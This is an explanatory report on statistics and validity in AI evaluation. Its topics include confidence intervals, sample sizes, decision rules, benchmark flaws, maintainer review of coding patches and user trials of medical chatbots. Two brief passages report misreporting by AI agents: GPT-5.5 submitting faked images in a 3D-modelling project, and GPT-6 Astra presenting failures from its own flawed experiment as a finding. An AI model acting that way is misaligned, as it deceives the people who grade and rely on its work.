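The report also recommends generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple GLMM gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty. Ability minus difficulty is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. A language model with an ability of 2.2 would answer a question of average difficulty, 0, correctly 90% of the time. On a question with a difficulty of 2, its log-odds would fall to 0.2 and its chance of success to about 55%. The GLMM estimates generalized accuracy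 by treating the difficulties as a random draw from a wider population of questions.

On GPQA-Diamond, GLMMs gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages, but with narrower error bars. Unlike the averages, they also showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models and that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. A question that is far harder than its writer expected may have a wrong answer key, so evaluators can use these difficulty estimates to choose which items to recheck.

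GLMMs can also separate the variance between repeated runs on the same question from the variance between questions. NIST compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One task is about reading simple tables of data, and the other is about judging whether arguments are logically valid. Models were more consistent on each question in the table task, but their results varied more from one question to the next. A team could therefore gain more from repeating runs on the logic task and from adding questions to the table task.

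### The objection to extra assumptions

A GLMM relies on more assumptions than an average does. The simple version above assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve and that each question is equally hard for every model. If these assumptions are wrong, the narrower error bars may give false confidence. An average is also easier for a manager or a customer to check.

NIST acknowledges the extra assumptions and claims the advantage only for GLMMs that fit the data well. It says that GLMMs provide some ways to check the assumptions, and that a failed check can expose a fault in the benchmark. It also argues that common methods already depend on unstated assumptions. For example, an evaluator who reports an average with an error bar has chosen between the two kinds of accuracy, but may have done so without realizing it.

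This is a good reason to state assumptions, but it doesn't follow that every evaluator needs a GLMM. Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that GLMMs are hard to fit to small samples and that Keller and colleagues' work covers only right-or-wrong scores. The retailer ran one assistant once on each of 200 cases, so it can't distinguish a request that the assistant always fails from one that it failed by chance. A simpler method is enough for its decision.

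### Are 184 acceptable cases out of 200 enough?

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if many teams each drew their own sample, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true rate. The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate, which gives 88.2% to 95.8% for the assistant. This formula works badly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that with 100 items, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a system gets every item right, the interval has zero width, which implies certainty that the system never fails.

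Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives the formula, where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

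With *p̂* = 0.92 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from 87.4% to 95.0%. It includes rates below 90%, so the retailer has not yet shown that the assistant meets the pass mark. The interval assumes that the graders marked every case correctly, and any grader error would add to the uncertainty.

The same reasoning shows how many cases the retailer needs. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the standard error with 200 cases would be 2.1 points, so a score two points higher would be unremarkable. The lower end of the interval reaches 90% only when two points equal 1.96 standard errors:

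*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 865

The assistant would therefore need to score 92% on about 865 cases. Scores closer to the pass mark require many more cases. A score of 95% would be enough with 139 cases, while 91% would require 3,458.

Planning a test of 865 cases would still be risky. If the assistant's true rate is 92%, it will score below 92% about half the time, and the test will then fail to show that it meets the 90% mark. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula that accounts for this risk. By that formula, the retailer needs about 1,666 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that an assistant with a true rate of 92% meets the mark.

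It should choose the number of new cases in advance and judge the assistant only on those. If it kept adding cases to the first 200 and stopped as soon as the interval rose above 90%, an inadequate assistant would have many chances to pass by luck.

### Comparing two versions

A retailer that only wants to know which of two versions is better may need fewer cases if it tests both versions on the same ones. Suppose the new version handles 184 of the 200 requests acceptably and the old one 176, a difference of four points. If the retailer treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points and the 95% interval runs from −1.9 to +9.9, so the old version could be better.

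Now suppose the retailer compares the versions request by request. They differ on only 16 requests, with the new version winning 12 and the old one 4. The standard error falls to 2.0 points, and the interval runs from just above 0 to 7.9. The comparison is more precise because requests that are easy or hard for both versions cancel out. Miller recommends such paired comparisons whenever two models have answered the same questions.

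Repeated runs also help more when comparing two versions. Wang measured the noise in comparisons of many pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more than the choice of questions. Averaging several runs could therefore reveal much smaller differences. But a significant improvement over the old version wouldn't show that the new one reaches 90%.

### No serious errors in 200 cases

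The assistant made no serious errors in the test, but this doesn't mean that its true rate is zero. If it made a serious error in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 200 would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, the retailer looks for the rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

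This is a one-sided 95% limit, which is suitable because the retailer doesn't mind if the rate is very low. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates it. Since 1.5% is above 1%, the retailer hasn't shown that the assistant meets the second pass mark either.

It would need 299 cases if it found no serious errors, 473 if it found one, and 628 if it found two. A test of 865 cases could contain up to three serious errors and still demonstrate a rate under 1%, so one larger test could show whether both pass marks are met.

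An assistant with a true serious-error rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, still has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a serious error. For much lower limits, such as one error in 100,000 cases, random testing becomes impractical because it would take about 300,000 cases without an error. The retailer would do better to prevent the error by design, for example by letting the assistant send money only to the account that paid for the order.

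### Related cases

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 requests consist of 40 groups of five, and that the five requests in each group are about the same faulty product. If the assistant misunderstands the fault, it will probably get all five wrong, so the fifth request adds little to what the retailer learned from the first four. Statisticians call such groups clusters.

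The **design effect** measures how much information the test loses. For clusters of *m* cases it is:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. It is 0 if related cases are no more alike than unrelated ones, and 1 if they always have the same result. With clusters of five and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 200 requests carry as much information as about 67 independent ones. The Wilson formula still works with this smaller number in place of *n*, as *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* describes. The assistant's interval widens to 83.0% to 96.4%.

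The effect can be even larger in real tests. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. A small model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. An ordinary 95% interval, which does not account for this clustering, contained the true score only 51% of the time. Miller found that the standard error tripled on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, once the calculation allowed for clusters.

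An evaluator can estimate the correlation from the test itself if it has many clusters, but not if it has only a few. With ten templates, the method Qiu tried for this produced intervals that contained the true value 85% of the time. Estimating the correlation from earlier results on other questions worked better, at 93% to 98%. The retailer would do better still to draw 200 unrelated requests. If it also wants several wordings of the same request, it should count them as one cluster.

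### A narrow interval around the wrong number

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the evaluator drew the cases from the population that matters. Suppose the assistant handles 96% of tidy, complete messages acceptably but only 80% of fragments typed on a phone, and customers send equal numbers of each. Its true rate is then 88%, below the pass mark. If the retailer tests 2,000 tidy messages and no fragments, the assistant will score about 96%, with an interval from 95.0% to 96.8%. Testing 20,000 tidy messages would narrow the interval, but it would still exclude the true rate.

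The retailer could weight fragments by their real share if the sample contained some, but it can't weight cases it never drew. Qiu gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, whose coding tasks come from 12 software projects. Only three projects have 40 or more tasks, so a test that takes 40 tasks from a single project can never include the other nine. No weighting of those 40 tasks can give an unbiased estimate for the whole benchmark.

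Test conditions can also limit how much adding items improves reliability. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks for AI agents, most of which had tested each model with only a few kinds of surrounding software. Where the small number of software setups was the main source of uncertainty, even unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The retailer avoids this problem by testing the assistant in its own software, but a vendor's ranking of models may not hold in that software. Hardy and colleagues add that a result can hold for new tasks built in the same way without representing real-world use.

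### Proof of adequacy or proof of failure

The assistant's interval runs from 87.4% to 95.0%, so the test has not shown whether the assistant meets the 90% mark. Whether to accept it then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Metrologists settle this with a decision rule, which states how uncertainty affects the decision to accept or reject an item. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a JCGM guide republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes three such rules.

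Under **simple acceptance**, the evaluator compares the score with the limit and ignores the interval. The assistant passes because 92% is above 90%. The rule is easy to apply, but when a score is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%.

**Guarded acceptance** requires proof of adequacy, meaning the whole interval must be on the passing side of the limit, so the assistant doesn't pass yet.

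Under **guarded rejection**, the evaluator rejects an item only if the whole interval is on the failing side of the pass mark, so the assistant passes. In OIML's example, police using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% have to measure about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h speed limit.

The choice of rule matters a great deal in a test of 200 cases, as the approximate chances of acceptance show for one assistant that is worse than the pass mark and another that is better:

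| Rule | Acceptable cases needed | Assistant with a true rate of 87% | Assistant with a true rate of 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 189 | Under 0.1% | 25% |
| Simple acceptance | 180 | 12% | 96% |
| Guarded rejection | 172 | 70% | Over 99% |

Requiring proof of failure makes sense when a wrong rejection would be a serious injustice, as with a fine or an accusation that a supplier broke its contract. It is a poor rule for deciding whether to launch a system, because it gives a company that wants a pass a reason to test as few cases as possible. With only 20 cases, an assistant that handled 16 acceptably (80%) would pass, since the upper end of its interval would be 91.9%.

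A company that has to prove adequacy benefits from testing more. Even a perfect score on 20 cases wouldn't be enough, because the lower end of the interval would be 83.9%. The drawback of requiring proof is that a small test will usually fail a good assistant too, which causes problems such as customers waiting longer for an employee. In the table, an assistant with a true rate of 93% would fail three times out of four, but with 865 cases it would pass nearly nine times out of ten.

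A retailer could reasonably accept more risk on the 90% mark, since employees can correct most of those mistakes when customers object. If it considers every true rate equally likely before the test, 184 acceptable cases out of 200 give about an 80% probability that the assistant's rate is above 90%, and a manager might launch on those odds. There is more reason to require proof for serious errors, because the customers they would harm have no say in the decision.

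The retailer should write down the decision rule with the pass marks before the test. This retailer requires proof that the assistant meets both marks, so while the larger test runs, the assistant can draft decisions but an employee has to approve each one.

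## When the benchmark measures something other than the work

While the retailer runs its larger test, a vendor offers it a newer model that scored 95% on a public customer-service benchmark. The benchmark has 5,000 items, so the confidence interval is only about 1.2 points wide, and a second team has reproduced the result. The score is reliable, but it may still be poor evidence of how well the model handles refunds.

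| Problem | How it could affect the vendor's score |
|---|---|
| Vague construct | The builders never decided whether "customer service" means correct decisions, polite replies or short chats |
| Easy-to-grade tasks | The items are multiple-choice questions about returns policies, because a program can mark them |
| Leaked items | The questions and answers are on the web, and the model learned them in training |
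| Optimization towards the score | The vendor kept every change that raised this score, whether or not it helped customers |

Neither the interval nor the second team would expose any of these problems, because both rely on the same items and the same scoring.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Such weaknesses are common in published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for new tests of language models. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model removed the clearly irrelevant ones. A team of 29 experts checked the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered the same questions about each.

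| Part of the benchmark | Finding |
|---|---|
| Construct | 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested |
| Tasks | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks |
| Items | 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks |
| Scoring | 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with an answer key |
| Comparison | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
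| Claim | 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measures its construct |

Reused items can carry over features that suited their original purpose. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it ends before 2025.

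Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

| Recommendation | In a test of the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what "handles refund requests correctly" includes and leaves out |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Don't fail a correct decision because of an unusual date format |
| Build a representative dataset | Draw requests at random, or in fixed shares from each type |
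| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | If some requests come from another shop, report how its policy differs |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some requests unpublished and check for leaks |
| Compare models statistically | Report the uncertainty of every score |
| Analyse errors | Read the failures and check that they concern refunds |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why a high score should mean good decisions for customers |

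A team could follow all eight and still be wrong about the last one, because an explanation can be convincing without measurements to support it. The team would also have to compare benchmark scores with results under more realistic conditions, a comparison that only 31.2% of the papers included.

### Good test results and poor results in use

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 documented cases in which systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. One was a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj trace the 28 cases to three failures.

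**Proxy displacement** happens when an evaluator treats a convenient metric as if it were the quality that matters. In one case, software for choosing which patients should get extra care predicted their cost to the insurer instead of their need, and selected too few Black patients.

**Temporal collapse** means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. Students who finish more exercises with a chatbot may be unable to solve similar problems alone a month later. Employees who check the refund assistant's drafts might work faster at first but gradually get worse at recognising unusual cases.

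**Distributional concealment** occurs when an average hides failures for particular groups. For example, the refund assistant's overall score could hide its weak results in languages other than English.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility, which they define as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal after using the system. Suppose an employee settles 8 disputed refunds an hour without the assistant and 11 with it, but catches 7 of 10 planted frauds without it and only 6 with it. The utility is +3 for refunds settled per hour and −1 for frauds caught. They prefer to report such indicators separately, because a combined score could hide the loss.

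The collection includes only cases that had gone wrong, so it can't show how often good scores mislead. The argument is about generative AI, but several cases, including the sepsis system, involve software that predicts outcomes. The three failures are still a useful list of things to check before relying on a vendor's score.

### How a need for clear grading changes the task

Coding benchmarks show how proxy displacement can begin with sensible decisions. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a software project and a report of a fault. It has to write a patch, or code change, that fixes the fault, and automated tests check the patch. The 500 tasks come from real faults that people had fixed.

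The benchmark's builders kept only fixes that the projects had accepted and that came with tests. Human reviewers then removed tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. These filters made the grading more reliable but favoured small, isolated faults. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that reviewers expected an experienced engineer to complete 39% of the remaining tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours.

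Engineers also design new features and work from vague requests, but the filters excluded most tasks of this kind. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small, well-described faults in projects like those in the benchmark, but weaker evidence that it can do an engineer's job.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Even for these small faults, a patch that passes the tests may not be good enough to use. In March 2026, researchers published a comparison of SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The models were GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

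The maintainers reviewed the patches on the website where they normally review code. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. The researchers didn't tell them which patches came from people and which from AI.

To save time, the main analysis used only AI patches that had passed the automated tests and counted all others as rejected. That would be unfair if the tests often failed good code, so the maintainers also looked at some patches that had failed. They found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks.

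Maintainers can also be inconsistent or unusually strict. To allow for this, the researchers gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 34 / 68 = 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

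The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for such patches could be anywhere from about 54% to 80% by the Wilson formula, and the published error bars don't include this uncertainty. Even at 54%, the gap would still be around 15 points.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons:

| Reason | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Code quality | The code was wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions |
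| Damage to other code | The patch fixed the reported fault but broke something else |
| Core functionality | The patch didn't properly fix the fault, or had bugs of its own |

The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches worked and were only badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. A pass rate would hide these differences, which matter because a badly written patch takes far less effort to repair than one that doesn't work.

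The researchers also estimated the task length, measured in the time a person would need, at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because nearly all the tasks are short.

The comparison covers only part of one benchmark and one kind of agent software. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised old human patches or the style of AI code. The researchers also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The evidence that the gap was growing is weak, since the trend largely disappeared when the researchers included only the leading model of each period.

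The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may write code that maintainers accept more often. The researchers also don't claim that agents can't pass review. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index avoids much of the gap between test results and client acceptance by grading work against the client's standard. It consists of 240 real projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, in 23 fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. An agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

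| Date | Best result | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In October 2025, high exam and coding scores were a very poor guide to whether agents could do freelance work. A year later the best agent completed two fifths of the projects, so the claim that AI does well only on artificial tests is now out of date.

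Better models explain only part of the rise. By July, the evaluators had added a second agent that played a demanding client. It checked the files against the client's instructions and asked for changes until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the other new models up to $50.

Human grading at this level is expensive, and AI graders could not replace it. 新智元 reports that automated grading ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of an object. A grader could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting the shape, the kind of work agents themselves find difficult.

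### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on the work of its own staff. In the first round (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help. The score was the share of Epoch's requirements for human work that the output met.

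Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Its two measures give different pictures of the leading models:

| Round | Model | Capabilities index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly tied | 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied | 82% |

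*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two newer models differed by 17 points on Epoch's work in the November round. A buyer who saw only the index would have had no reason to prefer either. None of the six models in that round met the full employee standard on any task.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job, because it may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that matter most. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who didn't notice the mistake would have published a false result, however good the rest of the report was.

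No attempt fully succeeded, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If an evaluator removes tasks that models have mastered, the remaining ones show what models can't do yet, but not what share of the whole job they can do.

The October round had only 11 tasks. Epoch's staff wrote the tasks, which resembled their own work, and judged the results. Another organisation could get a different ranking. Because its tasks and standards come from Epoch, the test is strong evidence about Epoch's work but weaker evidence about a law firm's or a shop's.

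### When test items leak into training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which can include test questions and their answers. A model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. This is called leakage or contamination, and Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith.

SWE-bench Verified is particularly exposed to training contamination because its projects are public and their corrected code has been online for years. Brand and Denain found that half of the reported faults date from 2020 or earlier. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, which models have probably seen many times in training. A company with private code can't assume that a model will know that code as well.

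An evaluator can look for leakage by writing new items of the same kind and comparing the scores. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, researchers found significantly lower scores on a new set of similar questions. The comparison works only if the new items are equally difficult. When Epoch tested whether models relied on prior knowledge of the video game *Slay the Spire*, it also had them play the sequel, released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs of the original and 35% of runs of the sequel, each at its hardest setting. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two rates don't show how much prior knowledge helped in the original.

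Private test items reduce the risk of leakage, but their scores are just as hard to compare. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks based on code licensed from companies, on which the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%. Models can't have found these solutions on the web, but the tasks also involve taxes, billing and changes across several services, so a low score could mean that the work is harder.

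### When developers optimize for the score

A benchmark score can lose its value even if no test data has leaked. Developers try many changes to a model and keep those that improve its score. Bean and colleagues compare this to repeatedly reusing the same validation data, because the methods that survive come to suit that benchmark.

Some of the improvement in the score is luck. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of the refund assistant on 200 requests, and every version has a true success rate of 90%. The standard error is 2.1 points, so if the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average, though customers would notice no difference between it and the others. The effect is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same requests, and retesting the best version on fresh requests would remove it.

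New test items don't help when a developer has learned to satisfy an incomplete metric. If the benchmark scores only the assistant's decision, the developer might shorten the explanations to make room for more checks of the policy. The score would rise on both old and new requests, but customers would understand less well why they were refused. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and the remedy is to measure what the metric leaves out, which here is how well customers understand the explanations.

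The software around a model can be optimized too. Brand and Denain report that custom software raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62.3% to 70.2%, and warn that software tuned for this benchmark may not work as well on other code.

### Hidden test data at NIST

NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme in July to address leakage by testing models on data their developers can't see. Organisations can supply a dataset nobody else can access and a meaningful task. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them all on the same data with the same metrics and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

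The programme began with results from a single model on three tests, which use data on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields.

Because NIST keeps the data, developers can't train on the test items or publish a score from favourable test conditions. But hiding the data doesn't ensure that the task represents anyone's work. NIST warns in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that users should not expect similar results on new data and tasks. Some generalisation might become possible once the programme has many more datasets.

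Secrecy also makes a test harder to check. OpenAI could find the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read them. Outsiders can't do the same with NIST's items, so they have to trust NIST and the organisation that supplied the data. And a developer that could submit many versions and see each score could still select the luckiest one without seeing any items.

AITE is most useful to the organisation that supplies the data, because the test then resembles its own task. The retailer could offer a set of refund requests, but NIST will accept very few new tests in the first phase. NIST would also test only the models, not the whole assistant.

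### The case for using benchmarks anyway

A flawed benchmark can still put models in the right order, and defenders of benchmarks can argue that buyers mostly need a ranking. The Remote Labor Index's automated graders greatly overestimated the scores but got the order roughly right, and correcting Terminal-Bench's faulty tasks hardly changed its ranking. The researchers who worked with the maintainers also accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing models.

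Rankings are less reliable for models with similar scores, and buyers are often choosing between such models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports early index scores in which GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering. A software company that relied on the overall index would have chosen the weaker model for its work.

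Tests based on real work can also disagree. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on the benchmark's 206 tasks, but on Epoch's tasks the model scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The builders of GDPx chose fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading because they expect the most capable models to be most valuable there. Both rankings may be right for the work they cover, but neither shows whether the leading model would meet the retailer's pass marks.

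Another reply is that tests like the maintainers' review are too harsh because they deny agents the feedback that people get. Better instructions would probably have prevented many of the complaints about style. Feedback could also help with more serious faults, and the Remote Labor Index now provides some through its second agent. But somebody has to notice each fault first, and human feedback takes time. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to write a patch and 15 minutes to review one from an agent. If the engineer accepts half the agent's patches and rewrites the rest from scratch, each patch takes 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes on average, which saves a quarter of the time. If a review takes 30 minutes, the agent saves no time. Repairing a patch would usually be quicker than rewriting it, so the saving depends on why patches fail as well as how often.

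A fair test gives the system the feedback it will get in use. A coding agent that works with a reviewer should be allowed to revise its patch, and the evaluator should count the reviewer's time.

The vendor's 95% can still help the retailer decide which models to try. Small differences between benchmark scores can disappear or reverse on another kind of work, so the retailer should shortlist every model with a similar score and test each one inside the assistant on its own customers' requests.

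## When users, inputs or workflow differ from the test

The retailer avoids many of the faults of public benchmarks by testing the shortlisted models on its own customers' requests. The results can still be misleading if the test gives the models facts that customers leave out, or ends before an employee acts on the output.

Suppose 1,000 customers deserve a refund but have unclear cases that need an employee's judgement. In 800 of these cases, the customer mentions the detail that makes the case unclear. The assistant escalates 95% of those, or 760, and wrongly refuses the other 240 customers. The employees are busy and read only the assistant's summary, so they decide 90% of the 760 correctly, or 684. Only about 68% of the customers get their refund, but the assistant would score 95% on a test with complete messages and no employees.

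### A medical trial with 1,298 people

The loss was larger in a randomized trial of medical chatbots reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). In the trial, 1,298 adults in the UK responded to written medical scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms. In one scenario, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

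The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group provided 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios without a user, and checked how often the models mentioned a relevant condition when they talked to participants:

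| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, mentioned to a user | Best course of action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best course of action about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. For example, if a third of the people with a model named one, about 47% of the control group did.

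The result for conditions is the clearest example of the models having a skill that users didn't benefit from. The models alone chose the correct course of action only 56.3% of the time, so their mistakes explain part of the poor result on that task.

### Where the correct answers were lost

Some of the loss occurred before the models could answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. The participants had the full scenario but, like patients, had to judge which details mattered, and a doctor would normally ask for missing ones.

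More of the loss occurred after the models answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices among the suggestions were barely better than random picks.

The models also made mistakes in conversation. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK. Some users made the models' task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

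Conversations with the refund assistant could go wrong in the same ways. A customer who writes "the kettle is broken" may not think to mention the burn that would send the case to an employee. Another may read "we can't approve this without a photo" as a final refusal.

### Why exam questions and simulated users gave no warning

Bean and colleagues checked whether scores on exam questions would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. An exam question contains the relevant facts and usually a list of possible answers, so the model doesn't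 need to find out what is missing or explain anything to a worried person.

Next, the researchers replaced the participants with language models that played the patient, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the best course of action in 57.3%, doing better than the human participants on both tasks.

The simulation mostly failed to show which scenarios people find hard. If it had shown this, it could still have been useful despite overestimating success. For the course of action, when simulated users scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For the conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores. The simulated users also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the best course of action or none did, whereas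 real people were usually divided.

A company could try to make simulated users more realistic by instructing them to forget details or misunderstand answers. But it would have to observe real people to know how often they do this. Simulated customers are still a cheap way to find crashes and obvious mistakes in the refund assistant before anyone recruits real ones.

### Newer systems and more favourable trials

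The trial's participants were not ill, and people in pain might try harder or think less clearly. The researchers also replaced 98 participants because a technical fault stopped the models from responding. This was reasonable in a study of conversations, but a real patient would have been left without an answer. The data come from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit.

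Evidence on newer consumer systems is disputed. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such a test contributes to the failures it records. Both used written cases without patients, so neither shows what people would do with the advice.

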